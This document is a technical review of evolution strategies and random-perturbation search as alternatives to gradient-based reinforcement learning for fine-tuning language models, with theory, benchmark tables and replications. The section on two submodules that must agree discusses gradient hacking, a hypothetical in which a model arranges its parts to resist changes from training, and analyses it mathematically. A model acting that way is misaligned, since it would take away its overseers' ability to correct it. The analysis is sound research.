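Some theory points the other way. Song, Choromanski and colleagues (2021), in *ES-ENAS*, were designing a search over both the weights and the layout of small networks, and proved a theorem about why picking the best mutation works badly for the weights. They give both methods B evaluations and the best settings for one step. The score has to be strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least α and at most β. If κ = β/α, the expected gain from the evolution strategy divided by the expected gain from the best mutation is at least of the order of

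(1/κ) × (√d − √ln B)² ÷ ln B

With 1,000 weights, κ = 10 and 1,000 evaluations, the evolution strategy gains about 12 times as much as the best mutation, ignoring the unspecified constant. Raising B improves the best mutation very slowly, because its downhill part grows only as √(2 ln B) while its sideways part has a length of about √d. B would have to be about 10²⁵ for the two gains to match in this example. Song and colleagues describe the number of evaluations needed to find an accurate direction as proportional to d for an evolution strategy and exponential in d for hill climbing.

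They also ran both kinds of method on 19 standard test functions. When all the variables were continuous, the evolution strategy outperformed the mutation-based methods.

Whitelam's result and this theorem don't conflict. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with d when a single round of mutation has to match a full gradient step, but hill climbing can take many small steps with one evaluation each. By Song and colleagues' formulas, the gain from one best-of-B step is roughly proportional to (ln B)/d, so with few candidates per step the total number of evaluations grows in proportion to d.

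The two results also assume different landscapes. Strong concavity requires a curvature of at least α in every direction, which rules out flat directions. The effective rank is then at least d/κ, so for a fixed κ it must grow with the number of weights. Whitelam's favourable case, however, depends on nearly flat directions. With a billion eigenvalues falling as k^−1.3, the largest is about 500 billion times the smallest. For that value of κ, the theorem's guaranteed ratio is far below 1, so the theorem does not guarantee the evolution strategy any advantage.

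The comparison also assumes that the evolution strategy uses a population about as large as the number of weights, which makes its gradient estimate accurate. For a language model, that would mean billions of variants, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 30. The theorem gives good reason to expect little from one enormous round of mutation and selection, but it doesn't show how well either method does over hundreds of small rounds.

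### Where the methods part ways

This equivalence depends on mutations being small enough that the loss is approximately linear. On language models the useful mutations are often larger, and the methods can then behave in opposite ways. In the Sudoku experiment, Dailey and colleagues trained on 800 problems for 500 rounds, and partway through, nearly every offspring scored below its parent. At that mutation size, a search that keeps the best model seen so far would have stopped improving, but the evolution strategy continued to improve.

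It could do so because it only uses differences between offspring. In a space with billions of dimensions, random mutations of a given σ have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. If a parent solves 700 problems and its offspring solve between 640 and 680, the update still moves towards the offspring that solved 680 and away from the one that solved 640. To check that the ranking was meaningful, Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 noise patterns at several sizes. Patterns that did well at large sizes mostly did well at small ones too.

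Smaller mutations sometimes produced offspring better than the parent, but training with them made much less progress. The number of correct answers changes erratically as the weights move, and for tiny mutations these erratic changes hide the effect of the slope. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the best σ balances this erratic variation against differences in curvature, and at that σ the average offspring can score well below its parent. The gap depends on a quantity they also call effective rank but define differently, as the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the k^−1.3 spectrum this is about 12, compared with 3.9 for Whitelam's ratio. If Dailey's effective rank is 100 and the slope is gentle, the average offspring is about five standard deviations below the parent, so a population of 30 would almost never contain an improvement.

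A large mutation can also jump across a valley to a different peak, which a small gradient step cannot do. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) treats the average of a Gaussian population as following a modified gradient, and shows that, under its conditions, a narrow spread confines the search to the nearest peak. A wide spread biases the search toward broad peaks, because an evolution strategy climbs the smoothed score, which is the average score of noisy copies of the model. A narrow peak with a score of 100 can have a lower smoothed score than a broad one with a score of 80, because most noisy copies of the model on the narrow peak land outside it.

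The methods also behave differently on plateaus, where the score is completely flat. Gradient descent stops there because the gradient is zero. Hill climbing accepts every mutation there, since none lowers the score, so it drifts at random and may eventually reach the edge. An evolution strategy has no score differences to work with if all its variants tie. Ties are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If two variants each have an independent 50% chance of solving any problem, they tie half the time on one problem and about 6% of the time on 100. Variants of the same parent tend to solve the same problems, which makes ties more likely.

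*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) derives a formula for the chance that two variants tie, using the model's accuracy, the number of problems and the correlation between the variants. The formula matched measurements in 12 settings with an average error of 0.02. The paper also found that near-ties can be harmful because a standard step divides the scores by their spread. With two variants, this turns a difference of one lucky answer into a full-sized update. On school mathematics and a question-sorting task, models trained by evolution strategies with a population of two got worse or collapsed with this step, but improved when it was removed. Some failures that seem to be caused by small populations may therefore come from how the search processes its scores.

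Whitelam's derivation also does not hold for scores that change in jumps, because it requires a slope. As the mutations shrink, nearly all the offspring score the same as the parent, which leaves no basis for selection among them. An evolution strategy can still get a usable direction from the smoothed score, but only if σ is large enough for some variants to cross a jump.

Recombination has no counterpart in gradient descent. A gradient depends on the loss around one point, while recombination combines two points that may be far apart. On the loss x² + 3y², one parent might be at (0.1, 1.5), with a loss of 6.76, and the other at (1.4, 0.1), with a loss of 1.99. A child that takes x from the first and y from the second is at (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.04. This works because x and y contribute separately to the loss, but the parameters of a neural network often don't. Shuffling the units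 within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so two networks can do the same thing with their parts in a different order. Splicing them can give the child two copies of one part and none of another.

### Two submodules that must agree

AI researcher Leo Gao devised an example in which gradient descent and a genetic algorithm seem to behave completely differently. It comes from discussions of gradient hacking, a hypothetical situation in which a model, or part of one, acts to stop training from changing it. In the example, a network contains two identical submodules. A combining function passes on their output if their outputs match and returns zero or nonsense if they don't.

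A mutation almost never changes both submodules in the same way, so nearly every mutation to them ruins the output and selection rejects it, which protects the submodules. Gao argues that gradient descent changes both at once, because the loss falls fastest when they move together. The sharp rise in loss when they differ doesn't affect the slope at the point where they agree.

If a smooth function combines the outputs of two redundant submodules, and its result depends on the output they share, redundancy can't make the gradient zero everywhere. This answers the objection that changing any single weight in a redundant system might not affect the loss, in which case every entry of the gradient would be zero and gradient descent would leave the weights alone. To see why, let C(a, b) be the combining function, and suppose its slope is zero in both a and b wherever the two outputs agree. When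 both outputs equal x, the result is C(x, x). As x varies, the result's rate of change is the slope in a plus the slope in b, which is zero for every x. C(x, x) is therefore constant, which contradicts the assumption that the result depends on the shared output.

The objection does hold for a different arrangement. Take two weights with the loss 1 − xy, starting from x = y = 0. Changing either weight alone has no effect, however large the change. Both gradient entries are therefore zero, and exact gradient descent stays put. But adding 0.1 to both weights lowers the loss to 0.99, and half of all random mutations give some improvement because they move x and y both up or both down, so hill climbing escapes. In practice, the noise from training on small batches would probably nudge gradient descent off that point, and the gradient would then grow.

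A stronger objection to Gao's example is that a sharp penalty for disagreement makes the loss very steep on both sides of a narrow path, so gradient descent has to take tiny steps to stay on it. Suppose the combined output is the average of a and b times exp(−(a − b)²/w²), with a tolerance w of 0.01. Both outputs start at 1, the target is 2 and the loss is the squared error. The gradient is −1 for each, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes both to 1.1, as Gao predicts. Mutations with σ = 0.1 improve the loss only about once in 160 tries, even with only two numbers to change.

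But the curvature across the path is about 80,000. At a learning rate of 0.1, any difference between the submodules grows about 8,000-fold per step, so a rounding error of one part in ten million exceeds the tolerance after two steps. Gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below about 0.000025, and it then takes tens of thousands of steps to get close to the target. Hill climbing with similarly small mutations also moves both outputs upwards on average, as Whitelam's result predicts. Much of the contrast in Gao's example therefore comes from comparing an infinitesimal gradient step with a mutation far wider than the path.

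## Can evolution strategies match gradient-based training on language models?

Before 2025, evolution strategies (ES) had a good record only on small networks. In OpenAI's 2017 study, ES roughly matched reinforcement learning on games and control tasks, but theory suggested that larger networks would be much harder to train this way. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) calculated that when a method explores by changing a model's weights, the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights. Reinforcement learning explores by varying the model's outputs, and in their analysis the amount it needs depends on the size of those outputs and the length of the task. Most attempts to evolve language models therefore tuned only a small number of values. Qiu and colleagues mention one that tuned 325 weights in a model's last layer and another that tuned up to 1,600 values in a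 small add-on.

Recent studies mostly compare evolution strategies (ES) with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then uses gradients to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. ES has matched or beaten GRPO in some studies and trailed it in others. In every study that measured how far the weights moved, ES moved them much further than GRPO did.

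### Thirty copies and one update

Qiu and colleagues' method starts from an existing model and repeats six steps:

1. Draw 30 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random generator, so the same seed always gives the same noise.
2. For one seed, generate Gaussian noise, multiply it by 0.001 and add it to the model's weights, one layer at a time.
3. Run this variant on the training problems, always taking the most probable next token, and record its average score.
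4. Regenerate the same noise and subtract it, which restores the original weights. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other seeds.
5. Subtract the mean of the 30 scores from each score and divide by their standard deviation.
6. Regenerate each noise pattern, multiply it by its normalised score, average the 30 results, multiply the average by 0.0005 and add it to the weights.

Storing 30 noise patterns for a three-billion-weight model would take 90 billion numbers, while storing the seeds that generate them takes 30. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, so variants' scores on the same problems differ only because of their model weights. The noise patterns are then averaged, each weighted by its variant's normalised score. If the variants average 50% with a standard deviation of four points, one that scores 58% gets a weight of +2 and one that scores 46% gets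 −1. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out the usual refinements, such as testing each noise pattern both added and subtracted.

### Results on Countdown

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). They trained on 200 puzzles for 500 updates and tested on 2,000 others, using the same ES settings for every model.

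The first version of the paper compared ES with small open-source implementations of GRPO and of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The February 2026 version adds implementations of GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO from VERL, a library for large-scale training. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, with the best reinforcement learning result from each group of implementations.

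| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best RL, older code | Best RL, VERL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
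| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES still leads on every model, but by less than it first seemed. Its lead on the three-billion-weight Qwen model shrank from 28 points to 17. On the smallest Qwen model, switching to the new library was enough to raise reinforcement learning's score from 0.5% to 13.5%, and the remaining 0.9-point lead could easily be due to chance, given only 2,000 test puzzles. The newer baselines may also be under-tuned, since the paper's appendix lists a search over four settings per model for the older code but only one configuration for each VERL method.

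Qiu and colleagues also used ES to train a seven-billion-weight mathematics model and compared it with three published models trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the starting model scored 26.5%, three ES checkpoints scored 45.6 to 48.3%, and the reinforcement learning models 40.8 to 49.6%. Qiu and colleagues had no separate selection set, so they picked the ES checkpoints by their scores on these same benchmarks, which probably raises the reported ES scores slightly. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2 to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but that experiment had no reinforcement learning comparison.

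### A replication that disagrees

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with VERL's GRPO on two small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion. They trained each model on 200 examples from each of four tasks, Countdown and three mathematics collections. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight model-task combinations, usually by three or four percentage points. The exception was school mathematics on the Llama model, where ES scored 55.2% and GRPO 53.8%.

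Both studies tested these two models on Countdown. For the Llama model, ES scored similarly in both, at 16.8% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 15.2% in Abdi and colleagues', but reinforcement learning scored 14.9% in the first and 37.6% in the second. Both studies used GRPO from the same library, so the gap is more likely due to the settings than the code. For the Qwen model, both methods scored higher in the second study, with ES at 53.0% compared with 37.3% in the first, and reinforcement learning at 56.4% compared with 31.0%. Since the ES code was the same, something else must have differed too, perhaps the puzzles, the prompts or the grading. Abdi and colleagues also report the peak of each training curve, whereas Qiu and colleagues report the score after a fixed amount of training.

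Model size may explain part of the conflict. Abdi and colleagues tested only models on which Qiu and colleagues had found modest ES leads, of 1.9 and 6.3 points. But the leads Qiu and colleagues found don't rise steadily with model size, and they differ considerably between the three-billion-weight Qwen and Llama models.

### Similar accuracy, distant weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on four tasks with 200 training examples each: Countdown, mathematics, multiple-choice chemistry and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows accuracy after they trained a fresh copy of the model on each task.

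| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The 300-update ES run beat GRPO on all four tasks, and the 100-update run beat it on three. However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that the longer run used 11 times as much compute as GRPO, and the shorter run 3.7 times as much.

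They then trained one model on all four tasks in order. With 300 ES updates per task, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply, so they used 100 for the remaining experiments. They describe the shorter training as comparatively stable, but averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy still fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% at the end, while under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on a three-billion-weight Llama model, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

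ES had some advantages in this sequence. With ES, chemistry accuracy rose by nearly six points before chemistry training began, while GRPO showed little such transfer. Results also varied less between ES runs. After the mathematics stage, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for ES and 5.9 for GRPO. Part of that difference comes from the measurements, because the untrained model's mathematics score already varied by 4.0 points across the GRPO runs and 0.35 across the ES runs.

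Hoy and colleagues tested abilities that none of the tasks trained, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about format and length. Under ES, the MMLU score fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 77.0%, 76.2%, 74.6% and finally 73.8%. Under GRPO, it ended at 78.3%. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so its sampling error is only about a third of a point, far smaller than the 3.7-point drop under ES. IFEval has 541 prompts and a sampling error of nearly two points, so its changes are much weaker evidence.

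ES also changed the model's output probabilities more widely than GRPO did. In the median of three runs, training on mathematics shifted the model's answers on chemistry by a KL divergence of 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had found lower divergence under ES when they trained a model to answer concisely. Hoy and colleagues saw the same when they trained on Countdown, where the divergence on that task was 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO, but they found no such advantage for ES on tasks outside the current round of training.

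The ES and GRPO models differed most in how much their weights changed. Measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, the distance from the original model after Countdown training was 87 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO. After all four tasks, it was 173 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO. Across the four stages, ES moved 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with only 2 to 4% for ES.

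Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two final models in proportions of 25, 50 and 75%. Accuracy changed smoothly across the blends, and some blends were more accurate than either final model. There was therefore no region of bad models between the two, although one might be expected between models so far apart. The two methods had still moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

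### A random walk with a slight slope

Hoy and colleagues explain these findings by treating most of the ES update as a random walk. Suppose the score didn't depend on the weights at all, and the variants' scores differed only by luck. The normalised scores would then have nothing to do with the noise patterns, but the algorithm would still multiply, average and update. Each weight would get a random push with variance α²/N, where α is the step size and N the number of variants. With d weights, the expected squared length of one update is α²d/N. Successive pushes are independent, so their squared lengths add up, and after T updates

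expected squared distance = α² × d × T ÷ N

In the Countdown experiment, α was 0.00075, d was about 4.02 billion, T was 100 and N was 30. The formula gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of 86.8, and the measured distance was 87.3. For 400 updates over four tasks, the formula gives 173.7, and the measured distance was 173.0.

This close agreement is persuasive because nothing in the formula is fitted to the data. Hoy and colleagues also tracked longer runs of 500 updates on the Qwen and Llama models. The squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly, at rates within 4% of the prediction. The main exceptions were the small normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 updates.

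The model learns only from the useful part of each update, which is tiny but points the same way every time. Over T updates, the useful part therefore grows in proportion to T, while the random part grows only as √T. On a straight slope, the useful part of one update is at most α long, so a hundred updates add at most 0.075 units of useful movement, compared with 87 units of random movement. The model still improves because most of the random movement is along directions that barely affect the task. The line between the ES model and the GRPO model also runs mostly along these directions, which explains why there is no barrier between them.

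### Why drift might cause forgetting

Changing a model's weights in a direction that barely affects its Countdown performance can still affect its general knowledge. When Hoy and colleagues pushed the model further along the ES direction, its MMLU and IFEval scores fell much as they did along a random direction. They suggest that general ability stays roughly constant across a broad region around the original model, but falls once the weights move far enough in any direction.

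Abdi and colleagues had already linked drift to forgetting. As they trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, they tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was near its peak after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the ES weights had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO weights. The timing fits the random-walk account, in which the weights keep wandering after the updates stop carrying useful signal. But the experiment covered only one model, one training task and one test of older abilities.

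Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found much less forgetting. They trained three models on the GSM8K school mathematics collection and tested them on five other tasks. The ES weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO weights, but average accuracy on the other tasks changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES. GRPO did slightly better, with gains of 0.7, 2.3 and 0.9 points. Ba and colleagues conclude that moving the weights far doesn't necessarily cause forgetting, and suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples.

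They also tested which weight changes mattered for the trained task by undoing every change of 0.0015 or less. This reset between 78% and 93% of the altered weights, but the models kept most of their gains, which supports the view that most of the changes do nothing for the task.

Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but the models' weights had probably also changed by different amounts in the two studies. In Ba and colleagues' three GSM8K runs, 78 to 79% of the altered weights had changed by no more than 0.001. If the changes follow a bell curve, the typical change was about 0.0008. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, it was 0.0014 after one task and 0.0027 after four. Qiu and colleagues' settings would give about 0.0020 after 500 updates. So the runs with clear forgetting also seem to be those with larger weight changes. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number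 of training examples while keeping the number of updates fixed.

The distance formula also suggests that reducing the wandering takes more evaluations. On a straight slope, useful progress is proportional to αT. For a fixed αT, the squared wandering is (αT)²d/(NT), which shrinks only as NT, the total number of variants scored, goes up. A builder can raise NT by using more variants per update or by taking smaller steps over more updates. Stopping early requires no extra evaluations, and Hoy and colleagues did that when they cut their runs to 100 updates. In their ICML 2026 poster, Qiu and colleagues list weight-space random walks and forgetting among the problems still to solve.

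### One answer or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal compute and measured how often a single answer is right and how often at least one of 32 answers is right. The first three rows below average scores on GSM8K and the five other tasks. The last row averages scores on four mathematics benchmarks after training on harder problems.

| Model | One answer: before | GRPO | ES | Any of 32: before | GRPO | ES |
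|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO gave better single answers than ES in every row, and ES left the seven-billion-weight model slightly worse than it was before training. With 32 attempts, ES did better than GRPO in every row.

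Ba and colleagues attribute this to GRPO reinforcing answers that are already common. If a model's most common line of reasoning usually works, GRPO makes it more probable, and rarer lines that would solve other problems become less probable. An ES population contains variants with different strengths. If one variant solves a problem 80% of the time and another 20%, and each gives one answer, at least one answer is correct 84% of the time. With two answers from a single model that has a 50% success rate, the figure is only 75%. Training produces a single model, so this benefit has to remain after the variants are averaged. Ba and colleagues prove that it does if the updated model's success rates stay close enough to those of a score-weighted mixture of the variants.

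The 32-answer advantage is real but modest, and it partly reflects the choice of tests. Nearly half of the Llama model's 1.8-point gain comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. On such a test, 32 random guesses will almost certainly include the right option, so a higher score may only mean that the model's guesses are more varied. To benefit from the advantage, a builder also needs a way to recognise the correct answer among the 32.

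Training with ES first and then GRPO gave mixed results. In the harder mathematics setting, splitting the updates evenly between them reached 52.3% with one answer and 79.2% with 32, close to the better method's score on each measure. On the Llama model, ES followed by GRPO did slightly worse than GRPO alone on both measures.

### Cheaper noise and larger populations

EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, builds noise from small matrices. In a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, ordinary noise needs 16.8 million random numbers per variant. EGGROLL's simplest version needs only 8,192, because it draws one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and multiplies them to fill the grid. The variants share the multiplication by the original weights, and each adds its own small correction. The method runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation with the model. Each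 noise pattern is very restricted, but the update averages many of them, so it can change the layer in many independent directions.

Sarkar and colleagues found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO in fine-tuning for reasoning. They also used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, which backpropagation handles badly. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with plain gradient descent. This shows that ES can train a model from scratch when the population is very large. It isn't evidence that ES is the better method for pretraining, because the two networks had different designs and plain gradient descent is a weak way to train a transformer.

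Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by building each noise pattern from one column and one row. For a grid of width 4,096, this raises the sampling variance of the update by only 0.098%. On a quadratic score, the average update is exactly the gradient. On more irregular scores it can point in a different direction, and they constructed an example in which it pushes the weights away from a peak. This error shrinks with smaller noise or with several columns and rows per pattern.

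EGGROLL's released code tests each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, and uses the difference in scores. Kaya and Hashemi test each pattern once and subtract the average score of the other variants, so they can test twice as many patterns with the same number of evaluations. They compared this method with EGGROLL 14 times on models of up to 14 billion weights, with equal running time. Eleven comparisons showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. On GSM8K, the gains over EGGROLL were 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 points for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Ba and colleagues also saw no benefit from testing both signs on GSM8K. They point out that the two variants' answers can diverge after the first few tokens, so the random variation in their scores no longer cancels.

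Larger models may not need larger populations. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 variants on GSM8K. After 300 updates, the smaller population's training score was lower by 3.5 points for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.5 points for one with 1.5 billion, and 0.3 points for one with 3 billion. However, the largest model had little left to gain, since even with 64 variants its score rose by only 0.7 points between updates 100 and 300.

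### Memory, communication and evaluations

The largest saving from ES is in memory. Qiu and colleagues' version stores the model and, briefly, the noise for one layer. GRPO stores the model plus gradients, optimizer state and activations. For a model with four billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take 8 gigabytes. Gradients at the same precision take another 8, and AdamW, the optimizer Hoy and colleagues used for GRPO, typically adds 32 for two running averages per weight.

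When training is split across machines, GRPO has to combine gradients for billions of weights. ES avoids this but has to regenerate the noise that produced each variant. With 30 variants and four billion weights, that requires 120 billion random numbers per update, unless the noise is low-rank, as in EGGROLL.

ES needs more evaluations in exchange for these savings. In the Countdown stage of Hoy and colleagues' experiment, 100 ES updates required 600,000 answers, while GRPO needed about 40,000. Each ES answer takes less computing because the model only runs forwards. Hoy and colleagues count a GRPO answer as four times the computing of an ES answer, since GRPO adds a backward pass and a check against a reference copy of the model. The fifteenfold difference in answers therefore becomes the 3.7-fold difference in computing.

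By the same count, the studies gave ES very different computing budgets. Qiu and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of answers, which gave ES about a quarter of GRPO's computing, and ES won. Abdi and colleagues also matched the number of answers per update, and GRPO usually won. GRPO also gave better single answers when Ba and colleagues matched the computing. Extra computing therefore can't explain ES's lead in Qiu and colleagues' results. The tuning of GRPO and the choice of tasks are likelier reasons for the disagreement.

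## Is random guessing around a trained model enough?

An evolution strategy scores variants of a model to decide where to move its weights. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, skips that move and combines the best random variants' answers by vote. It matched or beat reinforcement learning on many benchmarks. Later work reproduced these scores but disputes Gan and Isola's explanation, that variants specialized for particular tasks lie close to the pretrained weights.

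### One round of guesses

In its main form, RandOpt has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 variants by adding Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every variant on the same 200 examples.
3. Keep the 50 variants with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, collect an answer from all 50 and return the most common one.

The search takes a million answers, about as many as an evolution strategy with 30 variants needs for 167 updates. The variants don't depend on one another, so a builder with enough machines can test them all at once. On a cluster of 200 chips, a search with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes. The drawback comes after the search, when every question needs 50 answers instead of one.

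Gan and Isola call the last step a majority vote, but an answer can win with far fewer than half the votes. If eight variants answer 12 and the other 42 each give a different answer, 12 wins.

### How many guesses help

Solution density is the chance that a random perturbation improves the model's score by at least a chosen margin m:

δ(m) = probability that score(weights + noise) ≥ score(weights) + m

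If 120 of 1,000 variants beat the original by five points or more, the density at a five-point margin is 0.12. Among the Qwen2.5 models, density rose with size at every margin Gan and Isola report. With no margin, the share of variants that matched or beat the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

The no-margin figures are weaker evidence than they look. If noise only swapped a few right and wrong answers at random, about half of the variants would still match or beat the original. Much of the rise could therefore occur because large models tolerate noise better, even if few of their variants are experts. The rise at a five-point margin is more convincing because random swaps produce gains that large less often.

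Density also depends on the size of the noise. Gan and Isola measured it using noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is larger than any RandOpt uses. At that level, none of the smallest model's 500 variants matched the original on GSM8K, yet RandOpt raised that model's accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%.

Guessing fails when good weights are too rare. If one guess in 1,000 is an improvement, a search with 5,000 guesses finds five on average, but if only one in a million is, the search will almost certainly find none. On Countdown, RandOpt did nothing for GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights, and little for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. Gains grew quickly starting at about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the original models became good at the task. Models without pretraining stayed near zero at every size.

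In a toy experiment, random guessing helped only after pretraining on varied data. Gan and Isola took a small network for continuing curves and tested 1,000 random variants of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, noise barely changed the shape of the network's predictions, and no variant came close. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other curves, the variants continued the line in many different ways, and some were nearly right. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already right, so the variants could not improve on it. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety matters in the same way for language models.

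### Are the good variants specialists?

A variant that improves at arithmetic might be a better model all round, or it might have given up some other skill. To find out, Gan and Isola scored 500 variants on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. They ranked the variants on each task, calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and defined

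spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation

Discordance is 0 if every task ranks the variants in the same order and 1 if a variant's rank on one task gives no information about its rank on another. With seven tasks, it can reach 1.17 if the rankings conflict as much as possible. Discordance rose with model size, and plots of individual variants showed sharp peaks on some tasks and dips on others. Gan and Isola conclude that the variants are specialists.

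Discordance alone cannot establish this. If all the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, their rankings would be unrelated and discordance would be close to 1. Discordance may be low for small models because noise that damages a model tends to lower all its scores, which makes the rankings agree.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Gan and Isola gave RandOpt, PPO, GRPO and Qiu and colleagues' version of ES roughly equal training compute. The table shows the accuracy of three instruction-tuned models on Countdown and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

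| Method | Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | OLMo-3 7B, Countdown | OLMo-3 7B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 58.6 | 64.8 | 60.6 | 10.8 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 64.1 | 69.0 | 63.1 | 9.9 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 45.1 |
| ES | 55.6 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 60.3 | 39.1 |
| RandOpt, 50 votes | 58.4 | 68.7 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
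| ES, 50 votes | 61.9 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Across six models and seven tasks, RandOpt beat GRPO in 32 of 42 comparisons. But RandOpt used a vote over 50 answers per question, while GRPO gave only one answer. When the ES model also used a vote over 50 answers, it beat RandOpt in 26 comparisons, lost 15 and tied one. Gan and Isola acknowledge the imbalance and say they don't mean to promote RandOpt as the better method. They think its success shows that almost any search will work once pretraining is good enough.

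The reinforcement learning results may also be too low. GRPO left the Llama model at 10% on Countdown, while Qiu and colleagues got the same model to about 50% with reinforcement learning, starting from a similar score.

### How much comes from the vote

Most of RandOpt's gain disappears without the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compares the top variant alone with a vote among the top 50. For Llama on Countdown, the top variant solved 10.7% of the puzzles, no more than the original model, while the vote solved 63.6%.

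An ensemble like this can do well even if none of its variants does well alone. If the other 49 variants were no better than the top one, a puzzle received at most 5.35 correct votes out of 50 on average. Even if every correct vote went to a puzzle that the ensemble solved, those puzzles averaged at most 8.4 correct votes. The wrong votes must therefore have been spread across many different answers, or many variants gave no usable answer.

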